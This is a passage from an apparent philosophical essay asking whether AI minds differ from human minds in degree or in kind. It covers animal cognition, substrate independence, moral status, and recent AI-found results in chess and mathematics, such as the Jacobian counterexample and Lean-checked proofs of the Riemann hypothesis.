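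They do doubt that a larger brain is enough to explain the gap. Their computer model of human reasoning, called LISA, keeps the roles in a relation separate from the things that fill them, so it can represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" with the same parts. To do this, it needed another system on top of a simpler one that stores memories, and they think human brains must have something similar. If so, "more of the same" doesn't fully explain the difference between apes and people, and that difference may not be superficial on Economos's strict definition. But the new system could still have developed in small steps out of parts that apes have, so whether this is a difference in kind again depends on the level of description.

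### Objections to the gap

Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, says that most commentators who replied to Penn and colleagues disagreed with them, and that several cited dolphins and birds that seem able to reason about relations.

One reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributes the apparent break to the extinction of all our closest relatives. If Neanderthals and earlier humans were still alive, we might see a series of small steps. The gap would then be like those in Adler's rainbow with black bars across it. This is a good objection to calling the gap radical, but it is weaker against Penn and colleagues, who accept that there were intermediates and claim only that no living animal has the human ability.

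Another objection is that the animals may have had the wrong upbringing. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, notes that nobody knows which early experiences prepare children for this sort of reasoning, and suggests that animals might do better with the same experiences. In a later experiment that Wasserman worked on, two hooded crows learned to match items that looked alike, then matched pairs by their relation without further training. The crows may have been judging how varied the items were, so the result doesn't refute Penn and colleagues, but it does make it risky to infer from an animal's failure that it could never learn.

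The psychologist Louise Barrett disagreed with Penn and colleagues about where the difference between humans and other animals lies. She thought that the processes inside human and animal heads may be quite similar, and that people may be so much more capable because they build things outside their heads that help them think. For instance, we may be able to solve a logic problem by imagining a diagram only because people first drew such diagrams on paper. If Barrett is right, a similar gap between people and AI is less likely, because people could learn to use whatever diagrams or notations an AI invented.

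The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez and the linguist Derek Bickerton complained that the theory redescribes the gap without explaining it. Bickerton compared it to the explanation given by a doctor in Molière, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive" property. The complaint is fair, and it matters for predictions about AI. If we don't know what produced the step from apes to humans, we can't tell whether a larger or better-designed system would take another one.

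### Whether language was the last step

Bickerton's own explanation is language. An animal may have separate memories of how a leopard looks, sounds and smells, each of which sets off the right reaction, without having a single idea of a leopard. A word would tie these memories into one unit, which the animal could combine with others. Penn and colleagues think language is only part of the explanation. They argue that a creature has no use for complicated sentences unless it can have complicated thoughts, which would be useful even if it couldn't express them.

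Whichever came first, there is good reason to think this step can't happen again, because people can apply the ability to its own results. A maternal grandmother is a mother's mother, which uses the same relation twice, and multiplying by four is doubling twice. If you notice that these are alike, you have compared two relations between relations, and you can then compare that comparison with another. Apes seem to lack the beginning of this process. Once a mind has it, each further level needs more memory or chunking, but no new ability.

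This argument doesn't rule out a step of some other sort. An ape couldn't have described what it was missing, and we might not be able to either. A new threshold would require an operation on ideas that we can't build from the operations we already have the way we build multiplication from addition. If an AI got the operation by having more of what we have, the difference would be superficial, however dramatic its effects.

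The experiments on baboons suggest how to look for a difference in kind. Researchers would need a task that an AI and a person could both do, but that the person did by a trick. They would then change the task so that the trick no longer worked, as Fagot and colleagues did when they cut the display to two icons. If people then did no better than chance while the AI still succeeded, and years of teaching didn't help them, people would be in the baboons' position. The researchers would also have to give people paper and a computer, because otherwise their failure might only reflect the fact that they can hold only about four things in mind at once.

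### Love and the replacement argument

Some people think the difference between humans and AI lies in what they feel, and they usually have in mind a capacity that humans have and machines lack. Deutsch discussed the example of love with Patel. Perhaps an AI couldn't experience love because love depends on special hardware in the human brain, not just on speed and memory.

Deutsch answers with the same replacement argument he uses against Rees. If somebody were born without the part of the brain that produces love, a device that computed the same signals could replace it. Deutsch concludes that the person could then feel love, that love therefore does not require living tissue, and that an AI could have it too.

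The argument is convincing about behaviour, because if the device sends the right signals, the person will blush, write letters, and say they are in love. It is less convincing about the feeling itself, because it assumes that the feeling depends only on the signals. Someone who thinks experience depends on what a brain is made of will say the person now acts as if they were in love.

David Chalmers has an argument that supports Deutsch. He imagines replacing a person's brain cells with chips one at a time, each of which sends the same signals as the cell it replaces. The person will go on saying that they feel what they always felt. If chips can't support experience, the person's feelings must either fade gradually or vanish at some point, and the person won't notice in either case. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe of someone who is awake and thinking clearly. It is not impossible,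 but it is a strange consequence of the view that experience needs living cells.

No experiment of this sort could settle the question. If the chips send exactly the right signals, the patient will report no change whether or not the feeling has gone. If the patient does report a change, the obvious explanation is that the chips were sending the wrong signals.

### Energy and the material of minds

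The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks that replacement arguments leave out energy. Thagard's target is substrate independence, the idea that minds don't depend on any particular material, so that the same thinking could go on in a brain or a computer. The argument against it is short:

1. All real information processing depends on energy.
2. How a system gets and uses energy depends on its material.
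3. Information processing therefore depends on its material.

Thagard admits that this isn't a strict proof, because one thing can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third in any way that matters. The evidence therefore has to come from real systems. Brain cells run on sugar from the blood, while chips run on electricity. Chips also differ from brain cells in how much heat they give off, how much space they take up and how they keep time, so replacing brain tissue with them piece by piece might never work. Even the heart, which only has to pump blood, has been hard to replace. Surgeons first implanted a permanent artificial heart in 1982, but decades later doctors still mostly used such devices to keep patients alive until a transplant.

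A human brain runs on about 17 watts. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial neural network of the same size, run on conventional computers, would need half a gigawatt, about 30 million times as much and roughly the output of a nuclear power station. Newer chips that imitate brain cells need far less.

The vehicle argument treats the difference in energy supply between a car and a bicycle as a mere difference in degree, but Thagard shows that such a difference isn't always minor. On an account that Thagard adopts, cooking let our ancestors get more energy from their food, which allowed their brains to grow past a threshold at which they became capable of language and art. More energy led to new abilities, as more power got the load up the hill. But the vehicle argument allows for these superficial differences in kind. Energy is still a quantity, and a computation that takes 30 million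 times as much of it still gives the same answer.

Chirimuuta gives a more careful version of Thagard's argument in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*. Chirimuuta calls a system practically independent of its material if we could feasibly use a fundamentally different material to build something that does everything the system does. Chirimuuta thinks the brain fails this test because evolution selected against waste.

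To see why, imagine sending messages with your arm. If you use only two positions, up and down, each signal carries one bit. If the other person can distinguish 32 angles, each signal carries

$$\log_2 32 = 5$$

bits. The second code gets more out of the same arm, but only because it relies on how arms move, so you couldn't easily transfer it to a candle or a flag. Brains had to be cheap, so evolution probably used every property of living cells that could carry information, including a great deal of chemistry that artificial neural networks ignore. To reproduce all of this on a digital computer, we would have to simulate the chemistry, and Chirimuuta argues that nobody could afford to do that for a whole brain. Human-like AI on digital chips is therefore not feasible.

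That conclusion applies only to human-like AI, by which Chirimuuta means a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness, because it approximates what the brain does. Chirimuuta allows that digital systems may have "an alien form of information processing" that we might call intelligence. An AI doesn't have to copy the brain to arrive at the same thought, just as a calculator gets the right sum without simulating brain cells. The difficulty of simulating a brain is therefore weak evidence about whether AIs and people can understand the same things.

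The arm example also shows that the resources needed are a matter of degree, since five arms with two positions each can send everything that one arm with 32 positions can. Chirimuuta acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out whether simulating the brain's chemistry is merely beyond today's power supply or would take resources on a cosmic scale. Either would be a resource limit, possibly a permanent one, but wouldn't show that brains contain something computers lack altogether.

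Experience would make a radical difference only on the stronger view that a digital computer could simulate every molecule of a brain and still feel nothing. Searle held a view like this. If it is true, humans have something that no digital AI can gain by adding speed, memory or energy. The AI might still be able to have all our thoughts, except perhaps thoughts about what experiences are like. The car-and-bicycle argument compared only how humans and AI think, so it left out feelings, which matter a great deal to how we should treat an AI.

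### Moral status above persons

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Most people think a stone has none, a mouse has some and a person has more. If an AI differed from us as we differ from mice, we might wonder whether it would matter more than we do.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that having greater abilities than ours wouldn't give a being a higher moral status, though the paper is about enhanced humans rather than AI. On Buchanan's view, being a person is a threshold, which you reach, roughly, if you can act for reasons and answer to others for what you do. Everyone above the threshold has the same status, however strong these abilities are. We don't think a brilliant judge has a stronger right to life than someone who finds it hard to follow an argument. A being far above the threshold would therefore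 be our equal, as long as we are above it too.

In *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?* (2013), Nicholas Agar argues that a moral status higher than that of persons is possible. Part of the argument is that status rises from stones to mice to persons, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stopped rising at the level we happen to have reached. We can't say what ability would put a being above persons, but mice can't understand what puts persons above them either. Agar concludes that we shouldn't create such beings, because it might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their benefit, much as people now use mice in medical research.

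One weakness of the comparison with mice is that mice have no idea of moral status, while we have one and can ask what would justify a higher level. If persons have their moral status because they can recognise reasons and be held to them, it is hard to see what further ability in other beings would reduce our claim not to be killed. This favours Buchanan but isn't decisive, because if a further ability does matter morally, we may be unable to recognise its importance until someone has it.

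The kind of difference between an AI and us matters as well as its size. Stronger computation wouldn't entitle an AI to more moral consideration, since a machine that can tell whether programs halt doesn't deserve more consideration than a child. On Buchanan's view, greater speed and memory wouldn't either. Agar's argument requires a new cognitive threshold, though even a superficial one might be enough, because the difference between mice and people may itself be superficial.

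Experience could matter more than any of these. Many philosophers think that a being that can't feel anything has no interests for us to harm. If they are right and digital systems can't feel, an AI could understand far more than any human and still have no moral status. But an AI no cleverer than an average adult would have the same moral claim on us as any person if Deutsch is right that AIs could love and suffer as we do.

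## What present AI systems show

AI systems have found chess ideas and mathematical proofs that no person had found before, so we can now test whether people can follow them. Chess and mathematics suit this test because we can tell that an AI has found something real before anybody understands it, by checking whether the program wins or the proof is valid.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

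AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any human. An AI trained on human writing might share our concepts only because it learned them from us, but AlphaZero couldn't have learned its concepts that way.

AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, but it still ended up with many human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used the numbers inside the trained network to predict how human concepts, such as which side has the more valuable pieces, applied to a position. The predictions were accurate for many concepts. This suggests that the concepts are useful for playing chess well and aren't just a peculiarity of human brains.

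AlphaZero might also have concepts that people lack. To find them, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero selected from those it evaluated and rejected.

The researchers kept a pattern only if it was both new and teachable. A pattern counted as new if it fit AlphaZero's own games better than human games. To test whether it was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't learned the pattern, trained it on positions that illustrated the pattern, and checked whether it then chose the same moves as the full AlphaZero more often in other positions.

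Four top grandmasters then took a similar course. They looked for the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better the second time, by varying amounts. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), calls it "machine-unique knowledge".

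Four players are too few to tell us much about grandmasters in general. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. All of them took the course, so there was no control group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But one grandmaster learning one new concept would be enough to show that an AI can have a concept that is new to humans and that humans can learn.

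The study can't show that people can learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers discarded any concept that the student couldn't learn from examples. Those concepts are probably also the hardest to teach people, and the grandmasters never saw them.

### A counterexample that people could explain

A chess player can learn to choose better moves without being able to explain why they are better. Mathematics is a stricter test, because specialists can see exactly where an explanation has a gap.

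On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the discovery.

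The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps are locally invertible, meaning that you can work out which point you started from if you already know roughly where it was. The conjecture was that you can then always work it out without the hint. There is a simple test for local invertibility, because a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has to be the same non-zero number everywhere. For the new map it is always −2. Yet the map sends three different points to the same place:

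$$F\left(0,0,-\tfrac14\right)=F\left(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right)=F\left(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right)=\left(-\tfrac14,0,0\right)$$

You can check this with school arithmetic. For example, the last of the map's three outputs is $2x-3x^2y-x^3z$, which at the second point is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

But the arithmetic doesn't tell you why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao takes up that question in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which he posted on his blog the day after the announcement. In its raw form, Tao writes, the map looks like a massive miracle. It consists of three polynomials of degree up to seven, with up to 120 coefficients each, so there are 360 numbers to choose. The determinant could have degree 18, and every coefficient in it except the constant has to be zero, which makes

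$$\binom{21}{3}-1=1329$$

conditions. (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip.) Tao thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find a map that met them all.

The explanation starts from something much simpler, which is multiplying a linear polynomial $L$ by a quadratic polynomial $Q$ to get a cubic. Suppose somebody gives you the cubic

$$(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

and asks what $L$ and $Q$ were. Any of the three factors could have been $L$, with the other two multiplied together as $Q$, so you can't tell. Three different starting points lead to the same result. But if you know that $L$ was close to $x-1$, there is only one possibility, and that is still true if somebody changes the cubic slightly. So multiplication is locally invertible here without being invertible, as long as $L$ isn't also a factor of $Q$.

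The remaining step is to reduce this to three dimensions. $L$ and $Q$ have five coefficients between them. Tao imposes one condition that keeps $L$ from sharing a factor with $Q$ and also rules out doubling $L$ and halving $Q$, which would leave their product unchanged. A second condition, on the cubic, leaves a three-dimensional shape. Although the shape looks complicated, Tao shows that with the right second condition, polynomial formulas translate between it and ordinary three-dimensional space in both directions. There are essentially three types of second condition, and only one works. Tao can confirm this by calculation but says he doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

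People understand most of this result, though there is one step they can verify but not fully explain. Much of that understanding comes from chunking, since "multiply $L$ by $Q$" replaces a page of seventh-degree terms. Other mathematicians had explained the example geometrically before Tao wrote his version. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations, but readers can follow the argument in his post without one.

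### Checked by a computer before anyone understands it

A computer can also confirm a proof that nobody understands. Mathematicians write the proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how much such a check establishes.

The kernel can confirm only the statement that somebody typed in. The post gives a false version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right at first glance. It says that for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and any $n$ of at least 3, $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$. This is false because Lean counts zero among these numbers, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. A person has to notice such an error, which is much harder when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions, as it does for some of the theorems that AI systems have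 recently put into Lean.

Even when a computer checks a proof, people still need to understand what has been proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. About 290 of their theorems came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise.

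The most important example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another.

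Nobody has read the whole proof. At ten seconds a line, reading it for eight hours a day would take 16 years. Alpöge announced it before he had mastered all the mathematics it uses.

The proof has since become much shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take less than a month, although many lines would take far longer to understand. A judgment made on 20 November that the proof was too long for any human would have been out of date within five days.

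People can already follow the outline of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three stages. The proof begins with a limit on how high certain sums over the primes can rise. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums past that limit, so there can't be one. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there can't be one to the left either.

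Almost all the difficulty is in establishing the limit. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses without proving it, and relies on the Lean code for the missing parts. *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech news report published by Root.cz on 1 December, mentions two full reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language, 1,155 and 1,687 pages long. AI wrote much of both, and no independent person has fully reviewed either.

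Proofs that few people can absorb aren't new. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 journal pages written by about a hundred mathematicians. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared months before Alpöge's announcement. If the draft is correct, the result was within human reach without AI.

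OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically is another example of a proof that was checked before experts understood it. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post from November 2026, complains that experts assessing the proof released its Lean code but kept back a 1,147-page explanation while they tried to understand it. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to write similar explanations from the code. The post also argues that the theorem proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem rules out. A proof checker can't resolve that dispute, because it is about what the theorem means.

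Some mathematicians think that a proof nobody understands isn't mathematics. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compares producing such a proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for. It also fits the idea that humans and AIs share one network of thoughts, since people may still be able to understand a proof that an AI found first.

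### Why a short record settles little

People largely understand the Jacobian counterexample. As of early December 2026, they don't yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though computers have checked it. An AI might also find something that people could never understand, but there is no known case of this.

The record is too short for that to be strong evidence that AI differs from us only in degree. A result that was permanently beyond us would look, for years, exactly like one we hadn't understood yet, and the Riemann proof is only two weeks old. If people come to understand it, we will know that it was within reach, but continued failure to understand it would never prove that it wasn't. Closure is difficult to prove for the same reason.

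The number of cases is also small. Suppose that people had fully understood ten AI discoveries in a row, and that each new discovery has the same chance $p$ of being beyond us. The chance of a run of ten with no such discovery is

$$(1-p)^{10},$$

which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.26. So even after ten successes, we couldn't confidently rule out that a quarter of what AI finds is beyond us. The real cases are worse evidence than this, because people understand the easiest discoveries first.

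We have also been looking among famous open problems, where we are least likely to find ideas too foreign for us to state, if any exist. People thought of these problems and stated them, so an AI that solves one is answering a question we understand, even if its methods are unfamiliar.

### Whether minds lie on a single scale

Describing the difference between humans and AI as one of degree seems to assume that we can rank minds from less to more, and several writers deny that we can. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Even if people could follow everything an AI found, it would be odd to say that a system has "more" of what people have if it can prove the Riemann hypothesis but has trouble with a simple picture.

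Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in 2017 that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so nothing can be smarter than humans overall. Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, which nobody knows how to do. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly expects AIs to also have new combinations of abilities, and suggests thinking of them as aliens. Similarly, engineers who wanted to fly copied birds at first, but ended up with propellers and fixed wings, which no animal has.

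The view that humans and AI differ in degree doesn't require a single scale for the whole mind, and Kelly is right that there isn't one. Adler's definition requires only a scale for each property. For example, two runways differ in degree even if the longer one is narrower.

An overall ranking of minds can depend on how much weight we give each ability. Suppose one mind scores 9 for algebra and 3 for vision, and another scores 5 and 6. If the two abilities count equally, the first mind is ahead by 6 to 5.5. If vision counts for 60% of the total, the second is ahead by 5.6 to 5.4. Without arbitrary weights, we could rank one mind above another only if it was at least as good at everything and better at something.

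Kelly also concedes that all computation is equivalent if you ignore limits on memory and time, but he objects that real minds have those limits. So his many varieties of mind differ in what they do well within the limits, but they could all compute the same things without them.

One AI system can be excellent at a great many things, even though trade-offs still exist. This weakens another of Kelly's claims, that a "do everything" mind could never match specialised ones because every design involves trade-offs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a single model wrote papers in areas as far apart as number theory and statistical physics, mostly with about three hours of computing for each result.

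Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a similar view more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. This ability varies by degree along a huge number of dimensions, and they argue that any formula for combining these into one score will be arbitrary. Humans are a poor standard, since we can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.

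They call an intelligence familiar if its strengths and weaknesses follow the usual human pattern, and strange if they don't. AI is likely to be strange. It may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, even within one subject. They conclude that a silly mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent IQ score doesn't show that it has any.

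This is good advice, because both mistakes are common, but somebody could use it to excuse any failure. If a system kept failing at a large share of the things people want to do, we could reasonably call it less general than a person, even though we couldn't say exactly how much less.

### Pinker and Aaronson on superintelligence

Scott Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022) is an exchange about whether it makes sense to extend a scale of intelligence past the human range. Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real about people. People who do well on one part of a test tend to do well on the others, so statisticians can extract a single factor, called $g$. But Pinker compares $g$ to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with more powerful engines often have better suspension and sound systems, but he argues that this doesn't explain how engines work,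 and that extrapolating the ratings to a "supervehicle" would be fantasy.

Pinker adds that if superintelligence meant only a very high IQ score, we would have had it since the 1970s, when simple programs could beat people at parts of the tests, such as recalling strings of digits. He compares "superintelligence" to "superpower", a word he thinks covers several abilities with no single thing behind them. We would recognise someone who could fly, had X-ray vision and was almost impossible to hurt, but engineers build aeroplanes and X-ray machines separately.

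Aaronson replied that we could recognise a being whose understanding exceeded von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. He saw no reason in physics why one couldn't exist. The width of the birth canal and the body's supply of energy limited the size of the human brain, and it didn't evolve to do algebra. A universal computer can be used to talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums, but Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why anyone would expect one machine to do such different things.

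Pinker is right about $g$. It describes how abilities correlate in people, and they needn't correlate the same way in an AI. But Aaronson's worry doesn't depend on $g$, because it concerns many abilities at once: machines that can do everything important that we can do, and do it much better. His worry also leaves open whether the difference would be one of degree. An average person can learn much of what von Neumann discovered, so a being that surpassed von Neumann as he surpassed the average person might be able to teach us too.

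### Whether an uneven profile limits reach

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious. How we should interpret a failure depends partly on whether the system always makes the same mistake.

Suppose a model gets 97% of the answers right on an exam that people find easy. The examiners then ask every question five times, and give a mark only if the model is right each time. If the model always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will still score 97%. If it instead has a 3% chance of slipping on any question, it will get five tries in a row right

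$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

of the time. Real errors are probably a mixture. But a model that answers a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday is able to answer it, so mistakes of that sort come from a shortage of accuracy, which is a resource limit.

Suppose a model is brilliant at algebra but keeps failing on questions about simple pictures. An AI that had a human mind with extra speed and memory would be at least as good as a person at everything, including these questions. A lasting weakness on them would suggest that the model's parts were in different proportions from ours, or worked differently.

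A mind that is bad at a task can still reach the same thoughts in another way. A blind mathematician can learn a theorem from a description or by feeling a raised copy of the diagram. An AI that misjudges which of two lines in a picture is longer can still compare them correctly if given their coordinates. Likewise, people are very bad at keeping hundreds of polynomial coefficients in mind, but they understood most of the Jacobian counterexample once Tao and others had found another way to describe it.

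Uneven abilities would limit which ideas a model could grasp only if some idea required a weak ability and nothing else could replace it. Researchers could test for this by giving a model the same information as a picture, a written description and a table of numbers. If it failed with the picture but succeeded with the description, the problem would be in its vision. If it failed with all three, and kept failing after more training and with any tools it could use, it might lack the idea itself.
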